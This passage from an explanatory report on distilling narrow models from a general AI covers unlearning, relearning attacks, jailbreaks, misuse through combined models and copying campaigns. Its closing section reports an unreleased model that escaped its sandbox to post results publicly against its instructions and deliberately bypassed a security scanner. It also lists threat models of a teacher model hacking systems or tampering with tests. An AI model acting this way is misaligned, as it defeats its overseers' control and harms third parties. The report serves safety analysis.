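| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Llama's increase in unsafe replies could be due to chance, but the other two increases appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. Three larger students also got worse, by 0.85 to 8.4 percentage points.

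Part of the explanation may be that many of the teacher's replies were not plain refusals. A model that sorted them put about a third in a "boundary" category, for replies that stayed within the rules but discussed the sensitive subject at some length or went along with part of a request. A large model can do this safely, but a small student may learn to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary replies from the training data, two of the students became safer than they had been at the start, but the loss in mathematics remained.

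They also blame *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a narrow task damages what a model learned before. Their students had already learned to refuse from their original developers' training, and the new examples disrupted this. The drop in mathematics suggests that the damage was general. If training on refusals can do this, training on discharge letters, which contain no refusals, might too.

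Whether a student needs to refuse harmful requests depends on what it can output. A billing model that can only choose from a list of codes doesn't need to. A student that started as a chatbot and can still hold a conversation may have kept its knowledge of how to do harm while becoming less likely to withhold it.

### What a model factory could change

The company could start the student from a different base model than the teacher's. The theory and the early results both suggest that this would reduce subliminal transfer, and CTGT's censorship test is consistent with this. In most orders the student would be much smaller than the teacher and have different weights anyway, so the same-model experiments show a worse case than the factory's usual one. A student made by cutting the teacher down is an exception because it starts with some of the teacher's weights. If an unrelated model's vocabulary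 differs from the teacher's, the company may have to give up soft labels and token-by-token scoring.

Skills can pass from teacher to student even when the two have different base models. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and on summaries of its reasoning. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of long tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software projects. These results also show that small students can learn something about long tasks, although 28% is well short of what a paying customer would want.

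With *hard labels*, the student sees only the teacher's chosen answer, without the small probabilities that taught Hinton's student about 3s. Zhang and colleagues also cite another team's finding that distillation from a teacher's logits damaged safety about 50% more than distillation from its text. But hard labels did not preserve refusals in their own experiment, and the lists of numbers that passed on a love of cats were hard labels too. The factory would also have to take only one answer per letter, losing some accuracy, because repeated sampling reveals the teacher's larger probabilities.

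*Restricted output formats* for the teacher help less than one might hope. A preference passed to the student even through three-digit numbers, and a stricter format is hard to imagine. Leaving out the teacher's reasoning does reduce how much the student learns. In another of Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B reached 18% on AppWorld when it trained only on the actions of a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and 35% when it also trained on short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. But the student trained with its own reasoning left blank could still use what it had learned when it was allowed to reason again, so the skill was not limited to the training format.

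Restricting the student is probably more useful. Hinton and colleagues describe image classifiers that each specialise in a few easily confused classes and put everything else into a single "dustbin" class. They did this to make the classifiers smaller, but a billing student could also have one output for each code in the order and one for all the rest. The teacher's separate probabilities for kidney codes would then be combined into a single number, so the student would learn much less about kidneys. It also could not write an essay or a computer program. However, anyone with the weights could attach new outputs and retrain the student, and any general knowledge in its inner layers would make retraining easier.

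The remaining option is *off-task tests*, which can't prevent a student from learning things beyond its task but might detect them. The experiments suggest ways to make these tests more thorough. Nief and colleagues' wolf preference disappeared when they changed the system prompt, so the factory should test the student under several prompts, including the exact one used in training. Hinton's student showed its full ability only after a bias was corrected, and OpenAI's students scored higher with more tokens, so testers should adjust the student and give it a large token budget. Like König and colleagues, the factory could also train a control student on the same prompts with answers from a different teacher, then look for differences between the two students that are unrelated to billing. If it found something unwanted, it could start again from another base model or try to remove the ability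 through further training.

If the hospital group will receive the weights, the company should also train a copy of the student with some reinforcement learning on the abilities it is worried about, then repeat the tests. OpenAI's student gained 29 points on SEC-bench Pro after a small amount of reinforcement learning. A customer or a thief could do the same training without telling the company.

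## Narrow models as a safeguard against misuse

Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help attacking a computer network. But people keep finding prompts, called *jailbreaks*, that get around the refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The main safety argument for narrow models is that a prompt cannot bring out an ability the model doesn't have. If a billing-code model can't help someone break into a network, it doesn't need to be trained to refuse such requests.

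*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify. It also suggests that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so relying on many narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

A narrow model protects against misuse only if it lacks the unwanted ability, and a model that fails a test may have the ability without using it. Testers can check by briefly training the model on examples of the unwanted task, a method called a *relearning attack*. If the model learns the task much faster than a model without the ability could, the ability was probably already in the weights.

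### A medical model that only seemed narrow

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove a capability or body of knowledge from a model. Developers usually list what the model should forget, but nobody can list every harmful thing a model might say. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, listed only what the model should keep. They took small general chat models and trained them to minimise:

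> Loss = λ · E[log p(x)] + (1 − λ) · E[−log p(y)]

Here x is text that the model itself writes, y is text from a set of medical instructions and answers, and p is the probability the model gives to each. The first part lowers the probability of everything the model would normally write, until the model gives nearly equal probability to every token and produces gibberish. The second part is ordinary training on medicine, and λ sets the balance between the two. When a prompt produced near-gibberish, the system returned a fixed refusal instead.

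The table shows the results for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful questions that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Medical questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 18.1% | 42.9% |
| Medical training only | 9.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |
| Medical training with unlearning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 44.7% |

The second row shows that ordinary training on one subject doesn't necessarily make a model safe. Medical training alone left the harmful abilities in place and weakened the refusals, much as Zhang and colleagues' student models became less safe. Unlearning appeared to solve this with almost no loss of medical ability. As intended, it also removed a lot of harmless ability, and the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 18.5% to zero.

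But when Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on 400 examples from a general set of instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They concluded that their method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. The method is therefore unsuitable for a student whose weights are held by a hospital group. The group might even undo the safeguard by accident when it retrains the student on next year's billing codes.

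This weakness is common. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes relearning attacks that use small sets of examples to quickly recover supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can keep an ability while behaving exactly as if it lacked it. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

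A third model started from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So a model's weights can retain an ability that its outputs never reveal, but a student that starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs does not seem to acquire it.

A company with a general model has no equivalent of the English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher, and found that students with random weights still resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model itself. To save computing power, they then tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

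1. **Unlearn.** They suppress the unwanted ability in the original model. In one experiment, the model was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Its accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.
2. **Add noise.** They copy the unlearned model and damage the copy's weights.
3. **Distil.** They train the damaged copy on the unlearned model's soft labels until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the training text once.

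The damage follows a simple formula:

> new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · N

N is a set of random numbers like those that engineers use to start a new network. α controls how much of the old model is removed, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and receives a small random addition. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model remains. More heavily damaged models resisted relearning better but took more computation to repair.

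The researchers tested this with up to 500 steps of retraining, which for Korean meant about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and recorded the result from whichever worked best for the attacker. Other unlearning methods lost much of their effect after retraining, including two designed to resist it. At its strongest setting, the new method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from the beginning on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

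That is still a lot of compute compared with ordinary unlearning, which takes a short burst of fine-tuning. But a company that already plans to distil a model, as a model factory routinely does, can add an unlearning step first with little extra compute.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. The models in these experiments had only 100 million to 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary open model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The method made relearning harder but lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

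The researchers had to limit the damage to Gemma to α = 0.25. At 0.6, which had worked well in the small experiments, its general-knowledge score fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. They attribute the drop to too little training, since they distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google originally used. In the Korean experiment, repairing damage of 0.6 took about 35% of the original training text, which for Gemma would be about 700 billion tokens. A large developer could probably afford that once, but not for every customer.

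The billing-code student would not normally get this protection, because most distillation services start with a general model that someone else has trained. Starting each student from random weights isn't practical. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model only on their target data, it scored close to zero because it never learned basic language. It would be more sensible to suppress dangerous subjects in the general model, distil it once into a small base model with new weights, and start thousands of students from that base. The new weights would also reduce the risk of subliminal learning.

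Later work offers some support for parts of this approach. *DUET* (2026) compared a model instructed to withhold facts about Harry Potter with a student distilled to behave the same way. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions worked on the instructed model but not on the student. This is useful if the company hosts the student, but it doesn't show what would happen if a customer retrained it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) did test retraining. Its method acts on minor components of the model's internal representations, and retraining restored less biology and cybersecurity knowledge than with the unlearning methods that this one builds on.

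### Leaving dangerous subjects out of training

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. However, a company that wanted one base model without virology, another without cybersecurity and a third without either would have to train three models from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one model with removable parts instead.

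Each layer of the model has a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp is a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, the core learns from it only half the time, and the other modules stay off. Engineers can later delete the virology module and keep the rest.

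Roland and colleagues measured how much of a subject remained in each model by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. Their measure, the *compute ratio*, is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on that subject. The ratio should be about 1 for a subject that was kept and ideally 0 for one that was removed.

In a small experiment with children's stories, kept topics scored 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. One removed topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Both scores are well above zero because a model can predict much of any story from general knowledge of English. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on the four specialist subjects, and the scores for removed subjects fell as the models got bigger. Producing five versions this way took about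 as much training as one ordinary model, or a fifth of what filtering takes.

The modules removed subjects better than filtering did when half the training data had no labels. The average score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering treats unlabelled virology papers as general text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has started to specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled papers. This could matter a lot in practice, since nobody has perfect labels for internet text.

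They also retrained each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. Deleting a module resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while ordinary unlearning mostly failed. They say an attacker with much more data should expect to recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model. They have not tested the method on frontier models or checked whether the separation survives later training, such as turning the model into a chatbot. They measured only loss, which predicts practical ability fairly well but does not measure it directly.

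*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering works better as models grow and that it resists hostile fine-tuning. It raises the possibility that this trend reverses in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses or, after release, from examples that a user puts in the prompt. This is a greater concern for a large student than for a small classifier that can output only billing codes.

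### Why narrow skills are hard to isolate

Ideally, a company would train a student only on its task, but Michaud and colleagues give an example where this fails. They showed networks strings of zeros and ones and set four simple tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether four particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. In a harder task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

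None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. Of another 40 trained on the simple tasks as well, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network can work out the four simple answers first and then combine them, which is much easier than finding all 16 positions at once. A billing student might similarly struggle to learn which complications justify a higher payment if it has never learned what the complications are.

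Michaud and colleagues' result gives one reason a student may need broader training than its job seems to require. They admit that their task is contrived, and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

If broad training is necessary, a company could train a general model and then remove the skills it doesn't want. *Pruning* removes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of puzzles, then pruned as much as they could while keeping the ability to solve one family. After a little further training, the networks could often solve some of the other puzzles too, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied from network to network.

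They had more success when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero together. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny and the two families of puzzles were unrelated, unlike billing and medicine.

They also compared pruning with distillation on two more natural tasks. On recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached 97% accuracy with smaller networks and fewer examples. For predicting Python code, they pruned Llama 3.2 1B, trained it further, and compared it with new models that were either distilled from the larger Llama 3.1 8B or trained on code without a teacher. With the same amount of data, the pruned models did better than new models of the same size. After a little more training, removing parts at random worked about as well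 as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the model's knowledge of Python was spread widely through the network.

Pruning needs less data because the pruned model keeps some of the general model's weights, but this may also make it less safe. Lee and colleagues found that unwanted abilities can survive in old weights. Michaud and colleagues' comparison shows which method makes a good specialist with less data, but not which makes a narrow one, because they did not test what else their digit and Python models could do.

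Finally, they are unsure what a general model's intelligence consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to move a few of them into a small model. If it is a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model as good as a general one may be hard to build.

### Retraining and combining students

Even if a student model completely lacks a dangerous ability, someone who has its weights can try to train it in. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to make a released model resist learning a capability it never had. Without such protection, lacking the ability makes a model harder to misuse but doesn't prevent misuse.

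That may be enough, because a thief who wanted help with cyberattacks would do better to download a much more capable open model for free than to start from a small billing classifier. The student adds to the danger only if it is a better starting point than the open models. The company could test this in a secure setting by giving the student and a comparable open model the same amount of harmful training and comparing the results. This is a more realistic standard than proving that nobody could ever misuse the student.

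Someone can also misuse models that are each safe alone by combining them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is obviously harmful. An adversary can give the difficult part to a strong model that reliably refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weak model that refuses less reliably. In one experiment, the task was to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded at most about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, without the strong model having to produce anything malicious.

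Claude 3 Opus also wrote the test problems, and another AI model, GPT-4, judged the answers, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the jump. Combinations usually worked better when either model was more capable, and Jones and colleagues expected the risk to grow. The models they tested are now old, and freely available models have improved a great deal since. By April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed that its new V4 model was only three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

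Selling only narrow students would take the company's strongest model out of such combinations. But a student that writes excellent code could still do the difficult, harmless-looking part of a harmful job. Drexler had the same worry about safe components. Testing each student alone is therefore not enough, and the company should also test its more capable students in combination with open models and its other students. Testing every combination would be impossible, but billing classifiers and invoice readers would add so little to most harmful jobs that the company could leave them out of these tests.

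### General models behind safeguards

Developers already have other ways to limit misuse, and in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose different ones for models of similar ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model much better at programming and reasoning than Anthropic's earlier models. iPress' *Модель, яка "лякає"*, a Ukrainian reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic's security team found the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when told to. Anthropic therefore restricted it to a small group of trusted companies, hoping they would find the flaws in their own software before hackers did. The article adds that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand, so safety may not have been the only reason for the restriction.

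OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and tried to block its most dangerous uses. The model refuses worrying cybersecurity requests from ordinary users, but people vetted by OpenAI can make them through a programme called Trusted Access. OpenAI also monitors requests and can ban accounts. Developers often supplement such safeguards with *classifiers*, separate models that check prompts or answers for harmful content.

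The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. After six hours of work by experts, it also found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer reports that AISI could not verify the final version.

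AISI's finding supports the argument for narrow models, because GPT-5.5 had a dangerous ability that a jailbreak could unlock. It also shows an advantage of keeping a model on the company's servers. OpenAI could change GPT-5.5's safeguards after hearing about the problem, but it could not have changed model files already on thousands of customers' computers.

The table compares these approaches. "Thief" means someone who steals the weights of the model that customers use. In the last three rows, the company still has a general teacher model in-house, which someone could also try to steal.

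| Approach | What a customer gets | What a thief gets | What a determined misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public general model with refusals and classifiers | Help with almost anything except blocked requests | The general model, without the classifiers and with refusals that training can remove | Dangerous help for as long as a jailbreak works |
| General model for vetted customers | Nearly full ability if approved, nothing if not | The general model, as above | Nothing, unless they get hold of an approved account |
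| Student fine-tuned from a general model | One task, plus leftover general ability | The same as the customer | The leftovers, which retraining can strengthen |
| Student with ordinary unlearning | One task, with other abilities suppressed | The same as the customer | Suppressed abilities, after a little retraining |
| Student from a base that never learned the dangerous subject | One task, plus harmless general ability | The same as the customer | Only what they can teach it themselves |

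The last approach comes out best in the table, but some customers need the dangerous subject. The billing-code order doesn't require knowledge of how to attack a network or alter a virus, so the company can remove both subjects from the student without any noticeable effect on the hospital group's work. It can also limit the output to a list of codes. The most likely misuse is then padding bills, which insurers already look for.

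A student that finds weaknesses in software is different because the task itself is dangerous, as with the bank's repair model. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Removing that knowledge from a student model built for vaccine research would make it useless to the researchers. Training such a student well makes it more dangerous, and its small size makes it easier to copy and run than the general model.

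Narrowness still helps a little with these orders, because a laboratory that orders a student model for virology need not get other capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. But the company would have to check who the customer is, keep the model on its own servers and monitor its use. For the most dangerous tasks, it would therefore need the same kind of vetted access that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, and it should refuse to hand over the weights.

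## Copying a model from its outputs

Customers who buy access to a general model can save its answers and train another model on them. Doing this without the developer's permission is called *adversarial distillation*. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese developers of doing it with many millions of answers. A company that kept its general model in-house would avoid this, but outsiders could still collect answers from the narrow models it released.

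A developer can collect the outputs of the model it wants to copy through an ordinary account, without breaking into anything. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

The requests can also look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Copiers make such patterns harder to see by buying access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Toner (2026) warns in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate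 Committee on the Judiciary* that stricter blocking would probably catch legitimate customers as well.

### Which outputs copiers want

A model's reasoning is especially valuable to copiers because, as OpenAI notes, it can contain information missing from the final answer. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says copiers also ask models to criticise another model's reasoning, or to grade its answers and explain the grades. A copier can turn the grades into rewards for reinforcement learning. Copiers also want records of a model writing code and using tools over many steps, because these teach a student model to carry out whole tasks.

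Developers try to hide the reasoning, but this has proved difficult. OpenAI encrypts it and gives the customer's software the encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how people got around this without breaking the encryption, by taking a block from one conversation and asking a model in another conversation to write out its contents. Independent researchers did much the same with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company.

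OpenAI has since tested its defences with automated attacks. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Even at 0.9%, a copier who made a million attempts would collect about 9,000 pieces of reasoning, unless OpenAI closed the accounts first.

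### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models. It accused seven in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI described one campaign on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and gave a broader account on 20 November. The table gives the accusers' own figures. An *exchange* is one request and its answer.

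| Accuser | Accused | Period | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
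| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| | SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | July | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 accounts |
| OpenAI, November | DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot, for some attempts | 2026 | Action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week |

These figures measure different things. OpenAI's 16,000 requests were attempts to extract reasoning, and OpenAI did not disclose how many worked. Anthropic counts whole exchanges, and not all of them became training examples. It claims Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba's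 campaign was closer to plain copying. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then trained its Qwen models on the results.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report from before Anthropic's September disclosure. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that when American security agencies made similar accusations, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

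Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used, such as shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the underlying records. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking Moonshot to the campaign it reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

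It is even harder to tell how much the copying helped. The volumes are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on only 800,000 examples. But nobody outside Moonshot can compare Kimi K3 with a version that never learned from Claude. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She thinks distillation is probably not the main reason they keep up, and says it can replace only some stages of training. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before adding new restrictions.

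Copying also matters for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each concluded from their own research in 2026 that a general model's answers to harmless questions can make another model trained on them more capable of harm, even when the general model has safeguards.

### What withholding the teacher changes

People outside the company can't train on the teacher's replies if they can't send it prompts. Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. Copiers have tried to copy its public models in large numbers, but it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. We'd expect this whether or not anyone wanted to copy Mythos, though, because a copier without an account has no way to try.

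Copiers also seem to switch targets easily. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff gave up because of the safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. So withholding a teacher model would protect it, but copiers could still get similar abilities from a competitor that sold access to its own teacher model.

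Keeping the teacher in-house doesn't stop someone from stealing its weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes them awkward but not impossible to smuggle out.

The students can still be copied from their outputs. If the company hosts the billing-code student, a rival can send it discharge letters and save the codes it returns. If the hospital group has the weights, anyone who obtains the file can run the student unmonitored on millions of letters and read its full probabilities as well as its answers. They could copy the student almost perfectly, but that doesn't establish how much of the teacher's ability they would get.

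### How much one student gives away

A student can't reveal anything about its teacher that it never received. Information theory has a precise version of this, the *data processing inequality*. If the teacher affects the student only through the training data, and the copier has access only to the student, then:

> I(teacher; copy) ≤ I(teacher; student) ≤ I(teacher; training data)

Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The copier can't get past the limit on the right, however many questions it asks the student.

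For the billing-code order, that limit is small. Suppose the teacher labels 15,000 real letters, the most that Bedrock uses, and writes 20 tokens of codes for each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so all the labels together carry at most about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. If the teacher also writes the letters, at 500 tokens each, the limit rises to about 16 megabytes. Soft labels would raise it much further.

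The subject of those megabytes matters more than their number. They would be about billing, with some medicine and some habits of medical writing. Gudibande and Wallace's student models barely improved on tasks that their training data hardly covered. A rival who copied the billing student would therefore probably get a good billing model but very little of the teacher's skill in law or programming.

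The calculation assumes that the student gets nothing else from the teacher. This assumption fails for a student made by removing parts of the teacher, because that student contains some of the teacher's weights. It also fails for a student that starts from a base model distilled from the teacher. Every student built on such a base would carry whatever general ability the base had received, so a rival who obtained just one student's file would have a head start on all of it. The company could avoid this by starting from someone else's open model, but that model might contain knowledge of dangerous subjects that the company would have removed from its own base.

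### How much a thousand students give away

A thousand orders of 15,000 examples each would total 15 million examples, close to the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure. Ten thousand orders would total 150 million, about as many as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. By this crude count, a successful model factory would release as much of its teacher model's output as the largest known copying campaign collected.

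But the copier would get worse material, because it would receive the teacher's knowledge second-hand, with the students' mistakes added, and couldn't choose the questions that the teacher had answered. It might try to choose them by ordering students itself, and might well do so under another name, since Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service reselling American models. However, each order would take longer and cost more than a prompt, and would give the company a chance to ask what the student was for.

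The kinds of student released probably matter more than the number. A classifier that returns billing codes doesn't show reasoning, critique work or use tools, so even a thousand of them would give a copier little of what the 2026 campaigns sought. A copier could get much more from a student that repairs software and writes out its reasoning. For example, anyone who could copy DeepSeek's 32B student would have most of its teacher's ability at competition mathematics.

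It is uncertain whether many narrow skills would combine into a general model, and the evidence is indirect. NVIDIA merged specialists into a generalist for its flagship model, but it had built them for that purpose, whereas a copier would have to use whichever specialists customers had ordered. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a hard task only when they also trained on its simpler parts, which suggests that a copier's model could learn things that no single student knew. But even a thousand students trained on short tasks might have little of the teacher's ability to plan long ones or recover when something goes wrong.

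How much of the general model's ability someone could copy from the narrow models' outputs may also depend on whether that ability is a collection of skills or a single method, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If it is a collection, a copier could gather more of the skills from each additional narrow model. If it is a single method, the copier would see only the method's results in the outputs of most narrow models.

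In any case, a sensible copier would start from a strong open model that can already do many of the tasks. The students would help it only where they did better than that model. This suggests an experiment that the company could run before it sold too many students:

1. Test the teacher and a strong open model on a wide range of tasks, including many that no customer has ordered.
2. Train one copy of the open model on answers from all the students. Train a second copy on the same questions, with answers from the original open model.
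3. Test both copies again on the tasks that no customer has ordered, and see how much more of the gap to the teacher the first copy has closed.

The second copy shows what any extra training would do, which makes it possible to tell what came from the students. The company can run this test better than a rival, who might obtain only some of the students and couldn't compare the result with the teacher. It could repeat the test as orders accumulated, leaving out one group of students at a time to find which group revealed the most about the teacher. It could then host those students instead of handing over their weights, and return only their final answers.

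## Risks from a general model used only inside the company

If the company never sells access to its general model, customers can't jailbreak it and rivals can't collect its answers. But the company still has to train, test and use the model, and any of these could harm people who have never used it.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected AI companies to use their most advanced models internally first and never to release some of them, because a company whose model can do AI research may gain more by keeping it from competitors than by selling it. They warned that such a model might run with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny, although they had no public evidence either way.

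They concentrate on two outcomes. A model that secretly pursues its own aims could gain resources and influence while it does the company's research. Or very fast progress inside one company could give it power that outsiders fail to notice until it threatens democratic institutions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* adds that an employee might misuse the model, or a thief might get hold of it. For the billing-code order, these worries come down to four routes to harm:

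1. **The teacher acts outside its authority.** The company asks it for made-up discharge letters, and it breaks into a hospital's computers to look for real ones.
2. **An insider misuses it.** An engineer who should be filling the order asks the teacher to plan a cyberattack.
3. **Someone steals its weights.** The thief then has the general model that the company refused to sell.
4. **It corrupts what it helps to make.** It writes letters that leave a flaw in the student, or tampers with the test that would have revealed the flaw.

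### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models acted outside their authority. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an unreleased general model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one internal test, the model had to attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

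OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, an isolated computer that limits what a model can reach. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

The damage was small. OpenAI lost control of a research result, and other contestants used the method to set new records. Another time, the same model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem, and deliberately bypassed a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused access to the model, found that it became worse at remembering its instructions during long jobs, and trained it to remember them better. OpenAI also added a monitor that tracks the whole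 job, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each one looks acceptable.

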